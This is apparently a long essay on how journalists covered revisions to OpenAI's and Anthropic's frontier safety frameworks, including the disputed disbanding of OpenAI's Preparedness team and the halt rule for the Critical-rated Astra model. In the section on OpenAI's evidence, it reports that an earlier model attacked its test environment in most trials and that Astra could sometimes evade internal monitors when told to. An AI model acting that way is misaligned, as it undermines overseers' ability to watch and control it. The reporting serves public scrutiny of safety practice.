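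OpenAI denied the main claim on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. The Next Web put the denial at the top of its article and admitted that it had not asked OpenAI for comment before publication "and should have done". It added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

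The Next Web's page now has "disbanded" in its web address, "split up" in its headline, and "what changed, and what is disputed" as its title for search engines. A web address often preserves the wording of an early draft, so the first headline may have been stronger than the current one. The Next Web added the update above the original article, which still opens by stating that OpenAI "shut down" the team, a claim OpenAI disputes. The rest of the original article is also unchanged.

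Even so, The Next Web handled the correction better than CNN handled its story about Anthropic and the Pentagon. Readers of The Next Web can see the original claim, the denial and the outlet's mistake on one page.

Both sides describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. Constantin wrote that no single team now "holds the whole picture", and OpenAI answered that the specialists have the same boss. A shared boss is some evidence of coordination, but a head of safety has many other responsibilities.

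A reporter could have learned more by asking who now carried out the framework. The previous December, SiliconANGLE (2025) had described OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness, who would carry out the framework, develop threat models, run tests and set risk thresholds. OpenAI's reply to The Next Web did not say whether anyone still had that job.

The framework would not have settled the dispute. Version 2 gives decisions about thresholds and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership, so the company could have dissolved the Preparedness team without breaking its own rules. But the advisory group depends on staff to run the tests and write the reports it reviews, and its decisions would get worse if nobody had time to do that work properly.

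### Documents that did not replace the framework

OpenAI has published several other safety documents that a reader could mistake for the promised rewrite.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Frontier Governance Framework | Explains how OpenAI meets legal requirements in California and the EU |
| 28 September | Guidelines on safety cases | Describes the evidence OpenAI thinks it should have before it continues a large training run |
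| 18 November | Post on managing risk | Describes current controls from training to release |

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, the document with the most misleading name, almost three months before it announced the rewrite. OpenAI wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI explained that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's evolving practices. The Preparedness Framework also does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power.

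OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is closer in subject to the August promise. A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured, evidence-based argument that something is safe enough to operate. OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and its own text "initial guidelines", and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". That framework could be the revised Preparedness Framework or another document, and OpenAI had not finished it by late September.

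OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, accurately presented it as measures for three stages: research, use inside the company and public release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and its systems automatically stop a job if they detect that a model has got online. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Unlike much of the 2025 framework, these measures are specific enough for an outsider to ask whether they work. But the document describes OpenAI's current practice and can be changed whenever that practice changes, while the framework is supposed to set out in advance what OpenAI must do.

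By 19 August, OpenAI had removed the 2025 version from the featured items on its safety page and put newer posts there, as shown in the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policy pages. This did not withdraw the framework, and OpenAI's 1 September post on Astra still linked to the April 2025 update.

### Astra and the instruction to halt

Version 2 therefore governed Astra. It defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The framework's table of Tracked Categories then requires the halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

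OpenAI slowed down considerably in August, but it did not stop all work on Astra.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's rating of Astra | Training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" Critical | Pauses Astra work that does not meet the new security controls |
| 18 August | It may be Critical | Some Astra work continues; the largest planned run is on hold |
| 28 August | No announcement | Restarts the large run, for future versions of Astra |
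| 1 September | Critical | Still holds back some small experimental runs |
| 3 September | Critical | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

One of OpenAI's two possible defences depends on the word "specified". The sentence requires the company to decide which safeguards would be good enough, but not to finish building them before development resumes. On 7 August OpenAI listed isolated test environments, tighter network access, stronger protection of the model's weights and constant monitoring. If that list counts as a specification, OpenAI met the condition on the day it disclosed the problem.

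That reading makes the rule almost meaningless, because a company could end a halt by publishing a list. It also fits poorly with the rest of the document. For High models, the table refers to a High standard and to an appendix with examples of suitable controls and ways to test them. A Critical standard would presumably be similar but stricter. Searches found no published Critical standard, though the rule does not require publication and OpenAI may have written one for internal use.

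The other defence is that Astra was not formally Critical until 1 September. The framework requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but requires a halt only when the model reaches that threshold. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it believed that its safeguards were good enough for release, so on this argument no halt was needed. This is the better legal argument, but it also means that OpenAI could keep developing a model for 25 days after telling the public that it might be Critical, and that a slower assessment would have given it more time.

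Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on when the halt began to apply and when the company settled on a Critical standard. OpenAI has published neither date, so outsiders cannot tell. The practical harm may have been small, since the work that continued was under tighter controls than before.

OpenAI did not discuss the instruction to halt in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September. On 1 September, it wrote that a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment". Both statements are accurate summaries of other parts of the framework, but neither mentions the instruction to halt.

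### What OpenAI offered as proof

In releasing Astra, OpenAI applied the framework's test, saying that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests in tests designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model's training, and OpenAI relies on other filters and restricted access to stop those. The framework sets no minimum score to compare these figures with.

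OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around a test instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the trials and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of failures in such tests "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. This admission was important because the August announcement had relied heavily on monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

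### What reporters asked

Axios, which OpenAI gave the story first, on 7 August, came closest to reporting the halt rule. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" the framework. The framework does not mention slowing down. Axios also noted that in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and quoted Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. The comparison was apt, but Axios did not tell readers that OpenAI's rules still contained an instruction to stop.

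The question had faded by September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) covered the Critical rating through its effect on customers, a sensible angle for a business audience. Two days later, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) led with the company's claim about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It mentioned the framework's first Critical rating in a background section. Searches found no article that quoted the halt rule or reported OpenAI's answer to a question about it, though a reporter may have asked at the August briefing and not printed the reply.

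In September, OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes withhold a model, but not how it decides. In November it released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical for cybersecurity. The halt rule is less of a problem for that model, because OpenAI had been using its new controls for months by then. However, it had still not published the Critical standard that those controls were supposed to meet.

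## What reporters read for themselves and what critics supplied

Searches found no article that quoted OpenAI's instruction to halt work on a Critical model, although it is in a table on pages 5 and 6 of a public document. In April 2025, Fortune reported a change that was at least as hard to find, the narrowing of OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned models, because a former employee had posted about it. Coverage of the earlier revisions only partly supports the explanation this contrast suggests, that reporters learn what has changed mainly from critics. Many articles quoted no outsider on the revision, and the critics in the others mostly gave opinions on changes that the companies had announced themselves.

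### Ten articles compared

TechCrunch published *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) on the day of OpenAI's revision, and Euronews published *OpenAI says it could ‘adjust’ AI model safeguards* (2025) three days later. The table compares these two with eight other articles from April and May 2025 and February 2026. The sample is hand-picked, so it can't be used to estimate how often reporters quote critics or make mistakes. "Mixed" means that a person both praised and criticised the change.

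| Article | Outside voices quoted | Their view | Worked from | Own finding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 15 April 2025 | None | – | Full framework, interview with OpenAI | OpenAI's models had already reached medium for persuasion | Called replication a new category |
| TechCrunch, 15 April 2025 | None | – | Blog post | None, but set the post against a Financial Times report | Misstated the reason for automated tests |
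| Goldman and Kahn, 16 April 2025 | Seven named, one anonymous | Four critical, two mixed, one neutral, one favourable | Blog post and, probably, full framework | Compared the new release rule with the old one | Misread the old "medium" limit |
| The Decoder, April 2025 | None | – | Probably the blog post only | None | Said OpenAI would publish its Safeguards Reports |
| Euronews, 18 April 2025 | One, from X | Mixed | Blog post | None | Listed risk levels that OpenAI had abolished |
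| TIME, 22 May 2025 | None named | – | Interview with Anthropic | None, but had the story first | Said Anthropic had kept to its policy so far |
| Obsolete, 22 May 2025 | One anonymous, on voluntary rules in general | Doubtful | Old and new policies | The dropped promise to define ASL-4 | Overlooked part of Anthropic's disclosure, then corrected this |
| TIME, 24 February 2026 | One | Mixed | Early copy of the policy, interview with Anthropic | None, but had the story first | Overstated the old promise |
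| CNN, as copied by CP24, February 2026 | None on the policy | – | Blog post, TIME | None | Put the change a day after Hegseth's deadline |
| Engadget, February 2026 | One, taken from TIME | Mixed | Blog post, new policy, TIME, Axios | None | Wrote "adopt" for "adapt" |

Only four of the ten articles quote an outsider on the revision itself. They quote nine people, eight of them in Fortune. Euronews reused Steven Adler's X post, which Fortune had also quoted, and Engadget reused Chris Painter's comments to TIME. Obsolete also quotes an anonymous researcher, but the researcher was speaking in February 2024, more than a year before the story, about voluntary safety rules in general.

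Reporters seldom say which documents they have read, but their quotations give some clues. Axios quoted a passage about "systems that can do new science", which is on page 3 of OpenAI's framework and not in the blog post. Every statement by OpenAI that TechCrunch quoted is in the post. Goldman and Kahn quoted the competitor clause from the post, which mentions only a rival's "high-risk system". They also reported that the clause could apply to critical risks, which OpenAI wrote only in the framework, so they had probably opened both.

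TechCrunch made a small mistake that changes OpenAI's argument. It reported that OpenAI was relying more on automated tests "to speed up product development". OpenAI had written in its post that its models were already improving more often and that the tests had to keep up. TechCrunch may have been right about the motive, but OpenAI had not given that as its reason.

The Decoder's account is mostly accurate. Its main mistake, which comes from relying on the post, was to report that OpenAI would begin publishing Safeguards Reports. Under OpenAI's framework, these reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, and the company promises to publish only "information about safeguards", which it may summarise or redact. The Decoder also put "severe, novel, and irreversible harm" in quotation marks, although the phrase appears in neither the post nor the framework.

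### Finding, explaining and judging a change

To report on a revision, someone has to find the changed passage, explain what it now requires, and judge whether the change makes serious harm more likely. Anthropic's May 2025 footnote on theft by its employees shows how much these tasks differ in difficulty.

Finding the change took no expertise, because Anthropic had marked it in a redline.

A general reporter could also have explained the change, but only by reading the footnote. Anthropic wrote on its web page that the standard now excluded "sophisticated insiders" and used the same term in the change log, but did not define it in either place. In everyday English the term suggests cunning, so a reporter who relied on those summaries would have described a few unusually cunning criminals. In the footnote, Anthropic defined the term by access instead. A reporter who read that definition could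 have told any reader accurately that Anthropic's standard no longer requires protection against employees who can get access to the systems that run its models.

Judging the change was much harder, and depended first on how many employees had access. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 0.3% a year with 30 employees and about 6% with 600. Anthropic called the number of employees "relatively small", which at a large company could describe either 30 or 600.

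The one in 10,000 figure is invented, and a realistic estimate would take a security specialist. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to replace employees' standing access to the weights with temporary access that required a reason and a colleague's approval. The risk may be tiny if colleagues check carefully, because a thief would then need an accomplice, but the rule does very little if busy colleagues approve every request. A specialist would know how often such checks fail in practice and what else to ask about, such as whether one person could copy the weights out of the building unnoticed.

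Other specialists would have to judge how much harm a thief could do. A biologist could say how much an unguarded model would help someone make a weapon, and an AI researcher could say how much a rival would gain from it, but each would still need facts that only Anthropic had. A general critic of AI companies might well have found the footnote, but could have judged the harm little better than the reporter.

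The three tasks also help explain the errors in the table. Goldman and Kahn found a real change when they compared OpenAI's new release rule with the old "medium" limit, but they explained it wrongly because they missed that the old limit applied after safeguards. Euronews took a finding from Adler but explained it wrongly. It wrote that OpenAI was "shifting to only testing models" whose weights it would release, which, taken literally, would mean OpenAI had stopped testing the models behind ChatGPT. Adler was describing one kind of test, in which OpenAI trains a model to be dangerous before testing it.

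Expertise did not always prevent such mistakes. DeepLearning.AI, an education company that writes about AI professionally, had misdescribed the same release rule in 2023. Explaining a rule mostly takes patience with definitions, and a court reporter may have more of that than an AI researcher.

### What the companies' documents make easy

OpenAI announced some of its April 2025 changes in the blog post, listed others only in the change log, and left several out of both. The five articles from that month in the first table mostly followed the post.

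| Change | In the blog post? | In the change log? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor clause added | Yes | Yes, as a clarification | TechCrunch, Goldman and Kahn, The Decoder, Euronews |
| Persuasion removed | Yes | Yes | Axios, Goldman and Kahn, Euronews |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to research | Listed, but not as a move | Yes | Euronews, as a new risk |
| Safety drills given less priority | No | Yes | None of the five |
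| Promise to test fine-tuned versions narrowed | No | No | Goldman and Kahn, Euronews, both from Adler |
| Testing at every doubling of effective compute dropped | No | No | None of the five |

The row on nuclear weapons shows how a post can mislead without containing a false statement. OpenAI wrote that it was "introducing" the Research Categories and listed nuclear and radiological abilities among them, but the post didn't mention that OpenAI had tracked these abilities under stricter rules since 2023. Euronews therefore reported that OpenAI was "also evaluating new risks" and included nuclear threats among the examples, a mistake that reading the framework would have prevented.

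A company can leave changes out of its own change log. OpenAI introduced its 12 entries with "Key changes include", which doesn't claim to cover every change. In version 2.0, Anthropic committed to recording "any differences from the prior draft" in a change log, but the entry for that version describes only "the most notable changes". Anthropic could argue that the commitment took effect with version 2.0 and applied to later versions.

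But even the log's entry for version 2.2 omits a change. In the old insider footnote, Anthropic promised to improve its protections as part of its "ASL-4 preparations". In the new one, Anthropic ties the improvements to "ongoing preparations for higher security levels", which is vaguer about when they are due. This change matters much less than the exclusion of employees with access, and it may just be tidier wording, but its omission shows why a redline is more useful than a log, because software marks every altered word whether or not the company thinks the alteration is important.

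Anthropic provides redlines for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Reporters therefore get more help with small revisions than with large ones. The omission is understandable for 2.0 and 3.0, which were rewrites, but harder to excuse for 2.1. Anthropic's web page describes that version as "minor updates", so a redline should have been readable, and Anthropic used it to drop the promise to define tests in advance.

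A redline also shows only the changes from one version to the next. The redline that Obsolete mentioned in its correction was probably the one for version 2.2, which reproduces the whole change log, including the older entry for 2.1. A reporter who looked only for marked text could have missed that entry, since Anthropic had not changed it.

When a company completely rewrites its framework, the most useful document would be a list of every old commitment, showing whether the company kept, changed or dropped it. Neither OpenAI's change log for version 2 nor Anthropic's for version 2.0 provides this. Williams and Freund of GovAI had to compare tables in two versions of the RSP to work out part of such a list for version 3.0. That is a reasonable task for a policy researcher, but it would be slow for a reporter with a deadline that afternoon.

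In its change log, Anthropic gives its reasons for the footnote, so a specialist could answer them point by point. OpenAI's framework has a boxed explanation of each category it moved or removed. A reporter could have sent any of these passages to an expert and asked whether the argument was right, which is better than asking for a reaction to the whole document.

### Does a reporter's background matter?

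Research on medical news gives some idea of how much specialist reporters add. *Does It Matter Who Writes Medical News Stories?* (Wilson, Robertson and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,337 stories about treatments and tests that 12 Australian media outlets published between 2004 and 2009. Two reviewers scored each story on ten criteria, such as whether it described harms, gave costs, consulted independent experts and avoided relying heavily on a press release. A story's score was the percentage of applicable criteria it met.

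| Who wrote the story | Stories | Average score | Lead over unsigned stories, adjusted for outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No byline | 320 | 44.1 | – |
| General journalist | 193 | 44.8 | 0.1 |
| Overseas outlet | 39 | 50.6 | 1.2 |
| News agency | 415 | 54.9 | 7.5 |
| Health or science journalist | 142 | 56.2 | 8.1 |
| Specialist health journalist | 228 | 59.6 | 12.5 |

Specialists scored about 15 points higher than general journalists, or one and a half criteria out of ten. Adjusting for the outlet they worked for reduced the gap to about 12 points. Roughly two-thirds of the remaining gap was between general journalists and ordinary health or science reporters. If AI news is similar, a newspaper could get much of the benefit by having the same person cover AI regularly, even if that person never became a leading expert.

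The outlet mattered more than the type of author. Average scores differed by 26 points between the best and worst outlets, and by 15.5 between the best and worst types of author. A good reporter at an outlet that wants a dramatic story may have little control over the headline, as Engadget's and CNN's headlines about the Pentagon suggest.

The study has weaknesses even as evidence about medicine. Wilson and colleagues counted health reporters as specialists if they had at least ten stories in the collection. Only eight people qualified, and they wrote all 228 specialist stories, so the result may partly reflect eight unusually good journalists. The statistical model allowed for differences between outlets but not between individual writers. Wilson and colleagues also disclosed that they had worked as reviewers for the project that scored the stories.

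Applying the result to AI policies requires more caution. Stories score higher for consulting an independent expert, so the score can't show whether consulting one makes a story more accurate. On that criterion, Fortune's article scores a point higher than Axios', although Fortune made the larger mistake. The paper reports only total scores, so it also doesn't show how often each group of journalists consulted experts or relied on press releases.

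AI companies' press material probably also misleads reporters in a different way than medical press releases do. Wilson and colleagues describe researchers and institutions that want to exaggerate the importance of their findings, so a medical reporter who trusts the press release is likely to exaggerate it too. OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to play down changes that loosened their rules, and they used words like "clarify" and "minor". A reporter who trusted those words would probably have written no story, and a study that scores published articles can't detect that.

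Stories from news agencies scored about ten points higher than those by general journalists, so newsrooms without a specialist may do better to buy a careful account than to write one from scratch. In February 2026, CNN and Engadget both borrowed from TIME. Engadget repeated TIME's overstatement that Anthropic had required safety measures to be "guaranteed in advance". CNN, in the version that CP24 copied, described the old promise better than TIME had, saying that Anthropic should pause if its models' capabilities outstripped its ability to control them.

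### For and against calling a critic

The best reason to consult critics is that they remember what a company used to promise. No announcement from OpenAI would have alerted a reporter that it had narrowed its promise on fine-tuned models, but Adler remembered the old one. Euronews also included a nuance from his post that Fortune left out. He thought it better for OpenAI to drop a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted the company to be clearer about having dropped it. OpenAI could have answered this specific complaint about disclosure with a page number if it had disclosed the change.

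Critics can also put a change in a context that the company would rather avoid. Painter told TIME that Anthropic was going into "triage mode" because ways of assessing and reducing risk were "not keeping up with the pace of capabilities". He also said he liked the policy's emphasis on risk reports and public roadmaps. Engadget quoted all of this, so its readers learned that a change could be both understandable and a bad sign. But it did not mention that Painter had read the draft with Anthropic's permission. That detail affects how independent he seems, and it is easy to lose when one outlet borrows another's source.

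Of the eight people Goldman and Kahn quoted in Fortune, only Adler identified a change that OpenAI had left out of its announcement. The others responded to what the company had announced or to its conduct more generally. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, for example, described OpenAI's new treatment of persuasion without taking a side, and noted that the persuasive power of AI in politics was "still a contested issue". Gary Marcus discussed the competitor clause, then predicted that OpenAI would become a surveillance company selling private data, which is unrelated to the framework.

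The sample gives only limited support to the usual objection to relying on critics, which is that they choose the angle of the story. TechCrunch put the competitor clause in its headline without quoting a critic, and Axios reported the removal of persuasion the same way. Max Tegmark can't have chosen Fortune's angle, because the reporters added his comments after publication, according to a note at the end of the article.

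Critics had more influence over the wording. Euronews used Adler's phrase about OpenAI "quietly reducing" its commitments as a subheading, and Engadget adapted Painter's metaphor for the line beneath its headline, "The frog's water is beginning to bubble." In both cases, readers see a critic's judgement before they learn what changed.

Reporters also influence the coverage by choosing whom to ask. Fortune led with persuasion and quoted Oren Etzioni, whose organisation TrueMedia offered tools against AI-manipulated content. He was well qualified to discuss disinformation, but also likely to consider it important. The article introduces nobody as an expert in biological weapons or cybersecurity, two of the three Tracked Categories. A biosecurity researcher might have agreed with OpenAI's decision to concentrate on fewer dangers, or found a problem in the biology thresholds that the article's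 other sources would probably miss.

A reporter who relies only on the company's text avoids these problems but has others. The Decoder's article opens by stating that OpenAI had revised its framework "to better identify and manage risks", which was the company's own claim. It doesn't mention persuasion, so its readers would not learn that OpenAI had stopped tracking any risk. It does mention reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. It follows them with a reply from Johannes Heidecke, then the company's head of preparedness, that automation had helped to strike "a good balance", and includes nobody who disagrees with him.

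Interviews with a company can make outside comment harder to get. Three of the ten articles, from Axios and TIME, drew on such interviews, and together they quote one named outsider. A reporter who sees a policy before publication usually can't show it to an independent expert without the company's consent. Anthropic consented to this for Painter in February 2026, which improved TIME's article but also gave the company a say in who could comment.

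Reporters can also challenge a company by comparing its statements with other evidence. Axios did this when it reported that OpenAI's models had already reached medium for persuasion. TechCrunch contrasted OpenAI's confidence in its automated tests with a Financial Times report that testers had been given less than a week for a major model. The Financial Times' sources had also alleged that OpenAI ran many safety tests on earlier versions of models than the ones it released. This is ordinary reporting, and a general reporter may be as good at it as any specialist. But it tests the company's conduct, which can be better or worse than its policy.

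The method has its own risks. In the same article as the ASL-4 finding, Obsolete recalled a TIME report that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, then pointed out that the company's website listed only four directors. That was a good reason to question Anthropic, and the newsletter did, but it got no answer before publication. The list did not show how many of the four the Trust had chosen. Specialist reporters can also have ties to the field. The article discloses that its author had received funding from the Omidyar Network, an investor in Anthropic.

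Critics are most useful to a general reporter when they make claims that others can check. Adler said that a sentence in the 2023 framework had no full equivalent in the 2025 one, and a reporter could have confirmed this by searching both documents for "fine-tun" and "finetun". Etzioni wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. He may have been right, but no reporter could have found out by reading the framework.
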